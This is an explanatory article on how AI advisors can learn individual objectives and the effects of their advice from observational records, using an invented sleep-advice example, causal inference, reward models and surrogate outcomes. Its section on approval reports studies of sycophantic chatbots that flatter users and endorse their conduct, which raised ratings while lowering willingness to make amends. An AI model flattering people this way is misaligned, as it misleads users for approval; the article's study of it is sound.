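# Learning individualized objectives for AI advisors from observational data

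## What it means to advise one person from other people's records

Individualized advice is fitted to one person's circumstances and aims. Doctors and career counsellors have long given it, and people now also seek it from AI systems, especially chatbots built on large language models (programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce text of their own). Most of the information such a system can have about a new user comes from records of what other people did, how they fared and which answers they liked. Statisticians in medicine and economics have studied for decades how to turn such records into a recommendation for one person. This is now also a problem in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with what people want or what is good for them.

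People act on such advice, but not all of it. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of how personalised language models affect their users over time, cites an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI system's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) notes of the same work that following the advice did not improve the users' well-being. In another experiment that *Tailored to you* cites, few participants adopted moral advice when the system justified it badly.

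### One advisor and a thousand poor sleepers

In a simple invented example of the problem, an advisor for people who sleep badly can recommend either a strict schedule, with the same bedtime and wake-up time every day, or relaxation exercises. Of the 1,000 people who consult it, 600 work days and 400 work shifts. Everyone follows its recommendation, and a month later each person either sleeps well or does not.

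| | People | Sleep well under the schedule | Sleep well under relaxation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day workers | 600 | 60% | 40% | +20 points |
| Shift workers | 400 | 30% | 50% | −20 points |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 48% | 44% | +4 points |

If the advisor must tell everyone the same thing, it should recommend the schedule, since 480 people would sleep well with it and only 440 with relaxation. But this is bad advice for shift workers as a group, because only 120 of them would sleep well with the schedule, compared with 200 with relaxation.

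Statisticians describe the situation with *potential outcomes*, the results a person would have under each action, whether or not the person takes it. Each of the 1,000 people has two, one under the schedule and one under relaxation, and the difference between them is the *individual effect* (ITE in the literature). Here it can take only three values: the schedule gives a person good sleep that relaxation would not, makes no difference, or prevents good sleep that relaxation would have brought.

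The *average effect* is the mean of these differences over the whole population, 4 percentage points in favour of the schedule. The *conditional effect* (CATE) is the mean among people who share the same recorded traits, so it is +20 points for day workers and −20 for shift workers. The average is small because these two large effects nearly cancel, so a small average effect doesn't show that the choice of advice matters little.

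An *individualized rule* is a function from a person's recorded traits to a recommended action, and the *value* of a rule is the mean outcome if everyone in the population followed it. *Decision making and uncertainty quantification for individualized treatments* (2017) writes the rule as g(X), where X is the person's traits, and its value as V(g). Work pattern is the only trait recorded here, so there are four possible rules. Giving everyone the schedule has a value of 48%, and giving everyone relaxation has a value of 44%. Giving day workers the schedule and shift workers relaxation has a value of 56% (360 plus 200 people), and the reverse assignment has a value of 36%. The best rule gives each group the action with the higher mean outcome for that group.

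That rule still leaves 440 people sleeping badly, and some of them might have slept well on the other advice. Relaxation is the better advice for a shift worker about whom the advisor knows nothing else, but a particular shift worker may be an exception, and data of this kind can at best bound how common exceptions are. Nobody can observe both potential outcomes of the same unit, so nobody can observe the effect on that unit. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

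A shift worker could try the schedule in May and relaxation in June. Holland points out that this comparison assumes that the response to the schedule does not depend on when the person tries it, and that a month on the schedule does not alter the later response to relaxation. Both assumptions are easy to accept for a light switch, Holland's own example, but harder to accept for sleep, because rotas change and habits last. The statistical solution is to estimate a mean over many people instead of the individual effect. Every percentage in the table is such a mean.

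### Getting the percentages from records

An experimenter could estimate the table by assigning the two kinds of advice at random. An AI advisor will more often have *observational data*, records in which people or their advisors chose the action. Suppose doctors tend to recommend the schedule to patients with irregular hours, and 300 of the 400 shift workers follow it but 150 of the 600 day workers do. Of the 450 people on the schedule, 180 sleep well, which is 40%. Of the 550 who do relaxation exercises, 230 sleep well, or about 42%. The raw comparison favours relaxation, although the schedule is better on average by 4 percentage points.

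The problem comes from work pattern, which is a *confounder* in these records because it influences both which action people take and how they fare. Greenland and Robins (2009), in *Identifiability, exchangeability and confounding revisited*, describe confounding as the mixing of an action's effect with differences in risk that existed beforehand, and they stress the word "pre-existing". If the schedule leads people to drink less coffee, coffee is part of how the schedule works, and adjusting for it removes some of the effect under study.

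Comparing people within each group of workers corrects the error in the example. The rates are 60% against 40% among day workers and 30% against 50% among shift workers. Weighting the groups by their true sizes, 600 and 400, restores the 48% and 44%. This works only if, within each group, those who chose the schedule and those who chose relaxation would have fared equally well on average under the same advice, whichever it was. If anxious people preferred relaxation and also slept worse whatever they did, and no record mentioned anxiety, the corrected figures would be wrong too, and no one could detect the error from them.

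Adjustment also needs *overlap*, which means that every kind of person in the data has some chance of taking every action. If all 400 shift workers had done relaxation exercises, an analyst could not calculate from their records that 30% of them would sleep well under the schedule. The analyst could only make a very inaccurate guess based on day workers.

A quantity is *identified* if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it under stated assumptions. Identification comes before sample size, because a million records with the same pattern of choices would only make the misleading 40% and 42% more precise. If work pattern is the only confounder and overlap holds, the data identify the average effect, both conditional effects and the value of all four rules. Neither these data nor a perfect experiment would identify the individual effect.

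### What is good, and what brings it about

Whoever drew up the table in this example chose good sleep as the aim, and the person asking for advice may not share it. Suppose two day workers have identical traits, and each has a 60% chance of sleeping well under the schedule and 40% under relaxation. One spends the evenings alone. The other sings in a choir that rehearses until late, and would have to leave it to go to bed early. The singer might reasonably accept a 20-point lower chance of sleeping well to stay in the choir. Even an advisor who knew both individual effects on sleep perfectly would not know from them whether to recommend the schedule.

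An advisor thus has to learn both a person's objective and the effects of its advice. The objective is what counts as good for this person, including the *utility weights*, the relative importance the person gives to competing outcomes such as sleep and company. The effects are the outcomes that each piece of advice brings about. Records of actions and results are evidence about effects, while what people say they want, and what they choose when they understand the alternatives, is evidence about objectives. A choice can be weak evidence about both, since someone who picks relaxation may dislike early nights or may believe, perhaps wrongly, that the schedule would not work. More data about one does little to correct a mistake about the other. For example, if an advisor has the wrong objective for the singer, estimating effects more precisely will only make it more reliable at steering the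 singer out of the choir.

### Why one reward model settles neither

Developers commonly train chatbots on human judgements. Raters see two responses to the same prompt and choose one, and a *reward model* learns from many such choices to score responses. Developers then train the chatbot to make high-scoring responses more likely. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that a rater prefers response A to response B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) turns any number into a probability. Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) write in *PerSPL* that most reward models pool all comparisons and learn one notion of a good response for the whole population.

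Suppose that the sleep advisor is such a chatbot. All 600 day workers prefer the response that recommends the schedule, and all 400 shift workers prefer the one that recommends relaxation. A pooled model fits this 60–40 split by scoring the schedule higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, for every user. It would learn the same score from 1,000 identical people who each chose the schedule 60% of the time, so the pooled comparisons alone can't show whether users disagree with each other or are each undecided.

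Training this way also ignores how much each person has at stake. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the resulting model ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average probability of beating the others. Their example is a hypothetical college-admissions assistant whose customers come mostly from high-income families. Most of these customers prefer to read about topics other than the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the assistant mention it less. The majority gains a little, but poorer students lose information they need to see how they could afford college.

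The result concerns what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context, meaning anything that affects the raters' judgements but is missing from the model's input. When a user writes "I work nights", the decisive trait is in the prompt, and a pooled model can learn to score relaxation higher for prompts like that. A pooled model can therefore still give different users different advice. The problem arises with traits that users leave out or don't know are relevant.

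Personalised reward models score responses separately for each user. Xu and colleagues tested one on real users' choices between summaries of Reddit posts, with 100 labelled examples per user. It predicted the choice correctly 70.7% of the time, compared with 63.2% for a model pooled across users. The gap was narrower on chatbot conversations, at 83.0% compared with 80.3%. These results measure how well the models predict which text a person will pick. Such choices are some evidence about the person's objective, though Anderson and colleagues argue that judgements of this kind reward approval in the moment at the expense of how people fare later.

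Such judgements provide even less information about effects. The rater chooses between two pieces of sleep advice before following either. If a thousand raters agree that the schedule sounds sensible, the reward model will learn to predict that judgement, but the comparisons contain no record of whether shift workers who follow the schedule sleep better.

### Where the ideas come from

The idea of potential outcomes began in farming, with a 1923 essay by the Polish statistician Jerzy Neyman, published in English as Splawa-Neyman (1990), *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments*. Neyman wanted to compare crop varieties on a field divided into plots. He imagined an urn for each variety, holding one ball for each plot, with the plot's unknown potential yield written on the ball. When an experimenter draws a plot's ball from one urn, the balls for that plot are removed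 from all the others, because once a plot is sown with one variety, no one can observe what another would have yielded there. The precision of the comparison depends on how strongly the yields of two varieties on the same plot correlate, and Neyman saw that this correlation can't be estimated directly. He advised setting it to 1, as if both varieties responded alike to the soil, which may overstate the uncertainty. In the sleep example, the corresponding unknown is how many people would sleep well under both kinds of advice.

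*Methods in causal inference. Part 2* says that Neyman's work went largely unnoticed until the 1970s, but Greenland and Robins say that experimental statisticians were using the model by the 1930s, without its present name. Donald Rubin gave the model that name and, beginning with *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies* (1974), extended it to studies without random assignment. Holland then called it "Rubin's model", though he conceded that Rubin would trace the ideas further back. Greenland and Robins complain that this account "thoroughly botched the model's history".

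Economists and biostatisticians extended the study of treatment effects to the problem of choosing treatments. Manski (2004), in *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations*, considers a planner who must assign treatments to a varied population after seeing only a sample from a randomized experiment. A planner who knew how the population responds would choose the treatment with the highest mean welfare for people with each set of observed traits. Manski studies rules that minimize the largest possible shortfall from that ideal, a criterion known as minimax regret. James Robins extended potential outcomes to treatments that change over time in 1986, and Murphy (2003), in *Optimal dynamic treatment regimes*, showed how to estimate the best *treatment regime*, a sequence of rules that adapts to the person's history. These lines of work mostly took the outcome as given. *Estimation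 and Optimization of Composite Outcomes* (2017) used clinicians' past decisions to infer both how patients weigh several outcomes and which treatment rule would serve them best given those weights.

The vocabulary reached AI alignment only recently. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) treat a prompt and its two candidate responses as the treatment and the rater's choice as the outcome. Every rater has a potential choice for every possible pair of responses, and almost all of these choices are unobserved. The concepts of confounding, overlap and effects that differ between people all apply, including the confounding that arises when raters write the prompts themselves. The outcome is still a judgment of a text, whereas for a sleep advisor, a biostatistician would want the outcome to be how the person slept a month later.

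## Choosing which outcome counts as good for the person

A sleep advisor could record outcomes such as how a person slept a month later, what they thought of the advice, whether they kept using the advisor, and how they answered a questionnaire a year later. Its designers have to choose among these before they estimate any effect, and their choice can reverse the advice. The table below extends the invented example for the 600 day workers.

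| Outcome | When it is observed | Under the schedule | Under relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rates the advice as helpful | Same day | 45% | 70% |
| Still uses the advisor | One month | 35% | 65% |
| Reaches their stated goal of being asleep by midnight | One month | 70% | 45% |
| Reports being satisfied with life | Three months | 55% | 55% |
| Would choose the same advice again | One year | 65% | 60% |
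| Sleeps well | One month | 60% | 40% |

An advisor that maximized ratings or continued use would recommend relaxation to day workers, although more of them would sleep well on the schedule.

### Approval in the moment

Approval is a person's judgement of a response just after reading it, such as a rating or a choice between two responses. It arrives within seconds and costs little to collect, so reward models usually learn from it. An advisor that optimizes approval gives bad advice when the answer a person likes differs from the useful one. The typical result is *sycophancy*, or excessive agreement or flattery.

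The most direct evidence comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. They first found that 11 language models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than humans did, on average. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that all of these posters were, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. Stanford University (2026) gives the example of a user who had pretended to be unemployed for two years in front of a girlfriend. The model replied that this seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship".

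Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behaviour. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The chatbot was GPT-4o, instructed to treat the user's actions as either reasonable and justified or unreasonable and unjustified (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint).

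After the live chat, people who had talked to the agreeable version rated themselves 1.03 points more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were 0.49 points less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Both effects were larger in the imagined disputes, at 1.55 to 2.07 points for being in the right and 1.04 to 1.34 points for willingness to repair. Yet people rated the agreeable replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, so an advisor trained on those ratings would learn to agree. In the live chat, people who talked to the agreeable version were also 13% more likely to say they would return.

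These figures compare approval with disapproval. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version, because participants often took neutral replies as approval, so we can't tell from the experiments how either version compares with getting no advice. In the live chat, no outsider had judged the conflicts, so some participants who became surer that they were right may have been right. The experimenters measured intentions right after the conversation and didn't check whether any relationship suffered. The results show that approval can rise while willingness to make amends falls, but they don't show lasting harm.

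How much agreement is too much also depends on whose judgement the AI is compared with. Shaoshuai Meng raised questions about method and interpretation in a letter, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026). Cheng and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use chatbots as advisers, editors and assistants. Their baseline was the judgement of outsiders with no stake in the dispute, and they left open whether close friends would agree with the user more or less often.

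### Continued use

Return visits and subscription renewals measure whether people keep using a product, and a company can start counting them within days. They are flawed measures of an advisor's success, because someone who sleeps well after getting advice has little reason to come back. Use can also rise because a product got worse. When Microsoft deliberately degraded Bing's search results, users at first put more effort into refining their queries, and only gradually lost confidence and returned less often.

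*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the experience of 26 experts from online platforms and universities. The experts largely agreed that a change that raises a measure in the short run rarely lowers it in the long run. In 200 Netflix experiments, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. The exceptions often involve quality. Facebook removed some quality signals from the ranking of posts for a random group of users. These users were more active by most measures after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube demoted videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time fell by 0.5% in three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and overtaken that of a comparison group.

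This helps a company that wants to predict use, but the late outcome in these comparisons is still mostly use. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, point out that recommender systems moved from clicks to "long-term value" and then mostly measured that value as retention. Retention can rise with a habit the user would like to break.

### What people report about themselves

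A *stated goal* is what the user asks for at the start, and the advisor can check later whether the user reached it. Measuring success this way respects the person's own aims better than measuring approval or use, but people leave out what they take for granted when they state a goal. The choir singer in the earlier example might ask to be asleep by ten without mentioning rehearsals, and an advisor that optimized the goal as stated would succeed by getting her to stop going out in the evening. People also base goals on mistaken beliefs, such as the belief that everyone needs nine hours of sleep.

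*Self-reported well-being* covers more of a person's life. Anderson and colleagues suggest established questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, and follow-up questions days or weeks after a conversation. But people get used to changes in their lives, so their answers may stop reflecting a real improvement. A sleep advisor also has a small influence on life satisfaction compared with work, money or illness, so its effect is hard to detect. If only contented users answer the follow-up, the advisor will look better than it is. If the advisor learns from the answers, it may learn to cheer people up just before they reply.

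*Later endorsement* means asking people, perhaps a year later, whether they regret following the advice. By then they know what it is like to live with the choice, which they didn't know when they rated the advice. But people tend to become content with the choices they have made. The singer might leave the choir, find other friends and be glad she left, but she might have been just as glad had she stayed. In that case, her being glad isn't evidence that leaving was better. The advice may also have changed what she cares about, in which case the advisor influenced the judgment used to evaluate it.

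### Health, savings and other objective states

Blood pressure, hours of sleep and money in the bank don't depend on the person's opinion of the advice. Some outcomes of this kind can be measured within weeks, while others, such as survival or wealth at retirement, take decades. An advisor that optimizes one of them neglects whatever the measure leaves out, and the measure may not capture what its name suggests.

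*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) describes a well-known case of the second problem in American hospitals. A commercial algorithm helped to choose patients for a programme of extra care meant for those with the greatest health needs, but it predicted the cost of their care. Cost seemed a reasonable stand-in for need because sicker people usually cost more to treat. However, the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. The study calculated that removing this disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The algorithm predicted cost accurately for both groups, so an audit of those predictions would have found little wrong.

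Choosing a good financial outcome is also difficult because how much a person should save depends on what they want the money for. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) address this in *AI Financial Advice* by comparing advice with an economic model of a whole life. They asked 1,000 American adults to write prompts that described their finances and asked a chatbot how to spend and invest. They then simulated people from age 22 to at most 89. For each simulated year, they took a prompt from a survey respondent of similar age, income and employment, replaced its figures with those of the simulated person, and sent it to GPT-5.2. A second query turned the written advice into amounts to spend, save and invest. The simulation applied those amounts, added random investment returns and job losses, and moved to the next year.

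The yardstick is the plan that gives the highest expected value of a sum over the person's remaining years, which in its standard form is

Σ βᵗ · cₜ^(1−γ) / (1−γ),

where cₜ is spending in year t. The number β sets how much the future counts compared with the present, and γ sets how strongly the person dislikes risk and uneven spending. A person with such aims saves while working, spends the savings in retirement and keeps spending fairly steady through a spell of unemployment.

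Following the chatbot's advice would bring most respondents closer to these principles. Over 99% would own stocks, nearly everyone over 30 would have substantial savings, and the share held in stocks would fall after age 45. But people following the advice would cut spending too sharply after a job loss, even if they had savings, and would draw down their savings too slowly in retirement. When the researchers replaced the survey prompts with detailed ones written in the language of finance theory, spending became smoother, but portfolios still drifted with the market.

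The advice also varied with who wrote the prompt. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026) reports that prompts from people who had never asked an AI system for financial advice led to nearly $100,000 (5.7%) less wealth at age 60 than prompts from people who had. Prompts by women led to about 4% less than prompts by men, mostly because the model recommended fewer stocks. About two-thirds of the gender difference came from what men and women wrote. The rest appeared when the researchers added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to otherwise identical prompts.

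The yardstick doesn't maximize wealth at 60, so it doesn't justify treating these gaps as harm. In the simplest textbook version of such a model, without wages, the best share to hold in stocks is their expected extra return divided by the product of γ and the variance of that return. If the extra return is 5% a year with a standard deviation of 20%, a person with γ = 2 should hold 62.5% in stocks and a more cautious person with γ = 5 should hold 25%. The cautious person will probably end up poorer, even though the advice was right for them. Whether the AI should recommend fewer stocks to women therefore depends on their circumstances and attitudes to risk. In Vereckey's *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, Choukhmane says that clear benchmarks for this don't exist, and that some differences in advice are appropriate because men and women differ in life expectancy and income risk.

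The model also fixes retirement at 65 and counts only spending as valuable, so it leaves out aims such as stopping work at 55 to look after a parent. The study can therefore show how closely the advice matches a reasonable theory of saving, but not whether the advice is good for a particular respondent, and no respondent actually followed the advice.

### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

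Many of the outcomes that matter most arrive too late to train or correct an advisor. Medical researchers face the same problem and often use a *surrogate*, an early measurement that stands in for a late outcome, as tumour size does for survival.

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several surrogates into one prediction, using two sets of records. The first, usually from an experiment, contains the action people took, their traits X and their early outcomes S, but not the late outcome Y. The second contains traits, early outcomes and the late outcome, but not the action. From the second set an analyst estimates the *surrogate index*,

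μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x],

which is the mean late outcome among people with early outcomes s and traits x. The analyst then calculates the index for everyone in the first set and compares its mean between the two actions.

Suppose the late outcome is sleeping well after a year, and the early outcomes are sleeping well at one month and keeping a daily routine. In the second set of records, the chance of sleeping well after a year is 20%, plus 40 percentage points for people who slept well at one month and 20 for those who kept a routine. If, in an experiment, the schedule raises the share of people sleeping well at one month by 4 points and the share keeping a routine by 10, its predicted effect on sleeping well after a year is 0.4 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6 points.

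The method rests on three assumptions:

- *Unconfoundedness*: in the first set of records, no confounder is missing from the recorded traits. Random assignment ensures this.
- *Surrogacy*: among people with the same traits and early outcomes, knowing which action they took would not help to predict the late outcome.
- *Comparability*: early outcomes predict the late one in the same way in both sets of records.

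Athey and colleagues prove that data of this kind can't test the three together.

Surrogacy fails if the action also affects the late outcome through something other than the surrogates. Suppose people on the schedule give up their evening company, and the resulting loneliness lowers their chance of sleeping well after a year by 6 points without showing in either early measurement. The true effect is then 3.6 − 6 = −2.4 points, although both surrogates improved. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses the term *surrogate paradox* for cases where an action improves a surrogate that is associated with a better late outcome, yet makes the late outcome worse.

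The standard example is a class of heart drugs, including flecainide, that suppress irregular heartbeats. After a heart attack, patients who have many irregular heartbeats are more likely to die. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* describes the trial that tested whether suppressing them with these drugs also saves lives. The trial gave about half of its 1,498 patients one of two such drugs and the rest a placebo. The investigators stopped it early, after following patients for an average of 10 months, because those on the drugs were dying at 2.5 times the rate of those on the placebo.

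A hidden common cause of the early and late outcomes can also bias the index. People with plenty of free time may find it easier both to keep a routine and to sleep well for years, and the index will then credit the routine with the effect of free time. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) notes that such confounding makes surrogate-based estimates too high, and that short-term engagement can rise while long-term retention falls. According to Sigerson and colleagues, platform experts expect this bias in any index built from observational records. In a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, methods based on such records often gave biased estimates of the long-term effect and sometimes got its direction wrong.

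The method can still work well. Athey and colleagues tested it on a Californian job-training programme with nine years of follow-up. They hid the later results from one site, Riverside, and predicted them using records from three other sites. With six quarters of employment, earnings and welfare data, they came close to the true long-term effect on employment. An index can also guide individualized rules. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used one to decide which newspaper subscribers should get discounts. Rules learned directly from one to six months of revenue did no detectably better than the newspaper's existing practice, but Sigerson and colleagues report that the index led to results similar to those from the true long-term outcome. That outcome was the newspaper's revenue, though, so the study did not establish whether the discounts were good for the subscribers.

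Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies. This requires completed long-term studies, and Sigerson and colleagues say few platforms have enough of them.

### Who decides what is good

Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being into three kinds. On *desire* accounts, a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want, or would want if well informed, which supports using goal achievement and later endorsement as outcomes. On *experience* accounts, well-being is how life feels to the person, which supports using self-reports, ideally taken often. On *objective-list* accounts, some things, such as health, knowledge and friendship, are good for people whatever they think of them, which supports measuring those things directly.

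The experience, desire and objective-list accounts agree about many decisions, and in those cases an advisor doesn't need to choose between them. They disagree about false reassurance. If a chatbot wrongly tells a user that a quarrel was the other person's fault, and the user feels better and never finds out, this is a gain under a simple experience account. It is a loss under a desire account if the user wanted the truth, and under an objective-list account if knowledge or the friendship is on the list. A good rating isn't valuable in itself under any of the three accounts.

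Anderson and colleagues avoid committing to one account of what is good for a person. They propose that companies offer at least one optional mode trained and tested for long-term well-being, and they describe three possible training signals, each requiring more resources than the last. The first scores single responses for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as encouraging the user to consider the other person's perspective. The second comes from a model trained to predict from part of a conversation how things will eventually turn out. The third compares whole conversations by what users later report, such as how much they regret. The first two signals are surrogates and can fail in the same way that irregular heartbeats did as a surrogate. For example, a chatbot could learn to mention the other person's perspective in every reply without improving any friendships.

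Critics can object that long-term outcomes are too hard to measure. Denton and colleagues, who also want training to account for long-term well-being, concede that diary studies and repeated surveys don't scale easily, and that changes in someone's life are hard to trace to one chatbot feature. Follow-up also requires collecting intimate information. Anderson and colleagues answer that this collection should be voluntary and minimal, and that companies already optimize for engagement without anyone auditing how that affects users' lives. Their second point is a fair criticism of optimizing for engagement, but it doesn't make a noisy measure of well-being safe to optimize.

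The other main objection is paternalism. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks when an AI system may resist what a user says they want for the sake of their longer-term flourishing, and who has the standing to define flourishing: individuals, communities, companies or democratic institutions. Anderson and colleagues would let users choose between roles such as an assistant that carries out requests and a coach that challenges them. The system would explain its disagreements, and the user could overrule it. Anderson and colleagues admit that defaults and labels would still steer people. An optional coach also can't help people who never choose it, and they may not see a reason to. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, for example, participants often described the agreeable chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

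The *Model Spec*, which OpenAI first published in 2024, describes how its models should behave. Within limits OpenAI sets, a model should follow users' and developers' instructions and consider the intent and goals behind them. This puts stated goals first but allows other evidence. If the singer asks to be asleep by ten and later mentions that she has choir on Thursdays, an advisor following this principle could ask her which matters more.

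## Checking whether the records can show what advice does

Suppose the designers of the sleep advisor choose sleeping well a month later as the outcome. They then need to check whether they can estimate from their records how much each kind of advice changes that outcome, separately for day workers and shift workers. They can if four conditions all hold, but any of the four can fail in records of advice.

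### The four conditions

Let A be the action a person took, X the recorded traits, Y the recorded outcome and Y(a) the potential outcome under action a.

*Consistency* means that the observed outcome of a person who took action a is their potential outcome under a, so Y = Y(a) whenever A = a. This requires the label in the records to stand for one fairly definite action. A chatbot may describe the schedule to one user as a ten o'clock bedtime and to another as a fixed alarm, and it usually logs what it recommended, not what the user did. If half the people logged under the schedule never kept to it, the logs may show the effect of recommending a schedule but not of keeping one.

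*No interference* means that one person's outcome doesn't depend on the advice other people get. Couples who share a bed break this condition, because one partner's alarm wakes the other. Career advice can break it on a larger scale. Applying to a little-known employer may have worked for the few people in the records who tried it, but may stop working once an advisor sends thousands of users there.

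*Overlap* means that every action a has some chance of being taken for people with any recorded traits x, or P(A = a | X = x) > 0. Doctors create overlap by accident because they disagree with one another. Software that gives the same advice to everyone with the same traits removes it, so if users follow the advice, we can't learn from the software's logs how the alternative would have worked. Overlap is harder to achieve over a long sequence of decisions, or when every piece of advice is a different text.

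*No unmeasured confounding* means that among people with the same recorded traits, the action taken is unrelated to the potential outcomes. In the earlier example, unrecorded anxiety breaks this condition because anxious people prefer relaxation and sleep worse whatever they do.

Under these conditions, a plain average from the records equals the mean potential outcome:

E[Y | A = a, X = x] = E[Y(a) | A = a, X = x]

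= E[Y(a) | X = x].

The first line follows from consistency and the second from no unmeasured confounding. Overlap guarantees that the average on the left exists, and no interference means that Y(a) depends only on that person's own action. Subtracting the result for one action from the result for the other gives the conditional effect. An analyst can check overlap by counting, but can't confirm that way that there is no unmeasured confounding, because that condition concerns outcomes under actions people didn't take.

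### When motivation is missing from the records

Suppose half the people in each work group are motivated to improve their sleep. Motivation adds 40 percentage points to the chance of sleeping well under either kind of advice. It also raises the chance of choosing the schedule from 20% to 80%. The records contain people's work patterns but not their motivation.

| | Day workers, schedule | Day workers, relaxation | Shift workers, schedule | Shift workers, relaxation |
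|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motivated people who would sleep well | 80% | 60% | 50% | 70% |
| Other people who would sleep well | 40% | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| True rate for the whole group | 60% | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| Motivated share of those who chose this advice | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Rate in the records | 72% | 28% | 42% | 38% |

The true effects of the schedule are still +20 points for day workers and −20 for shift workers, but the records show +44 and +4. The error is 24 points in both groups, because the share of motivated people differs by 60 percentage points between the two kinds of advice and motivation adds 40 points.

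The error exaggerates a real benefit for day workers, but for shift workers it makes the schedule look better than the other advice when it is actually worse. An advisor that learned from these records would therefore give everyone the schedule. Going by the recorded rates, its designers would expect 60% of people to sleep well, but only 48% would. The correct individualized rule would achieve 56%. Nothing in the data looks wrong, because exactly half of each group chose each kind of advice.

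### Writing down the experiment first

Some errors in observational studies come from comparisons that no experimenter would make, rather than from hidden traits. Suppose an analyst counts people as schedule users only if they kept the schedule for four weeks, but counts everyone who opened the relaxation exercises as a relaxation user. People for whom the schedule fails tend to quit in the first week, so the analyst leaves them out of the schedule group, and the schedule looks better than it is.

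*Target trial emulation* is a way of avoiding such mistakes. As *Assessing the replicability of RCTs in RWE emulations* describes it, the analyst first writes a protocol for a hypothetical randomized trial. The protocol specifies who is eligible, which strategies the trial compares, how it assigns people to them, when follow-up starts and ends, what the outcome is, and how to analyse the data. The analyst then follows this protocol as closely as the records allow. For the sleep advisor, the protocol would start follow-up for everyone on the day they chose and keep the quitters in the group they started in.

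This can change the answer. A Swedish study emulated the IDEAL trial, which compared early and late starts to dialysis, and found almost the same estimated mortality for both, as the trial had. Conventional analyses of the same question credited one group with time its members had to survive to be in it, and they reversed the association. The example comes from *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent check of how well the method works. It covers 49 studies that had emulated real trials, giving 106 pairs of results.

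Wang and colleagues divided the relative effect in each emulation by the relative effect in its trial, so a value of 1 means perfect agreement. The average was 0.97 (95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.03), so the emulations showed no clear overall bias. Individual pairs agreed less well, with a correlation of 0.58 between emulations and trials. Both results pointed clearly to the same side of "no effect" in only half the pairs. The correlation was higher, at 0.83, in the 62 pairs where the emulation closely matched the trial's design.

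These figures are encouraging for drug research, but they are much weaker evidence about advice. Drugs were the treatment in 99 of the 106 pairs. Wang and colleagues left out behavioural, lifestyle and educational interventions because these are hard to standardize and measure, but most of what an AI advisor recommends falls into these categories. Agreement was also worse when a treatment took time to work, as a new habit usually does.

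Analysts in all 49 studies could also have known the trial's result, because they worked after it was published. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier comparison by Hemkens and colleagues of 16 cases in which the observational study came first. Those studies markedly overestimated the benefits of treatment. The choice of trials may also make the method look more accurate than it is. According to *DESIGN DIFFERENCES EXPLAIN VARIATION IN RESULTS*, the RCT-DUPLICATE project chose its 32 trials partly because insurance records contained the data needed to emulate them. In an older set of 29 reviews that did not require this kind of design, *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* reports statistically significant differences in opposite directions in 17.6% of comparisons.

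Individualized advice also depends on conditional effects, but these benchmarks mostly compare average effects. *Uncovering Bias Mechanisms in Observational Studies* (2025) describes newer methods that compare conditional effects and automatically find the groups of patients for whom records and trials disagree. It also cites work by Fawkes and colleagues showing basic limits to how far a trial can validate an observational study.

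### Known zeros and small experiments

Even a perfect protocol wouldn't have solved the problem of motivation, because the records would still have lacked any measure of it. A *negative control*, which is a comparison where the true effect is zero, can at least show that something is missing. For example, choosing a sleep schedule today can't change whether someone went to the dentist last year. If people who chose the schedule had many more dental check-ups last year than people with the same recorded traits who chose relaxation, the two groups differ in some way that the records don't capture.

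*The Illusion of Learning from Observational Data* (Wu, Salazar and colleagues, 2026) shows how to use such comparisons to combine records with an experiment. In its model, an experiment estimates the true effect θ with random error, while observational study j estimates θ + b_j, where b_j is its bias. The paper starts from Gerber, Green and Kaplan's result that if an analyst knows nothing about the biases, the best estimate gives the observational studies no weight, however large they are.

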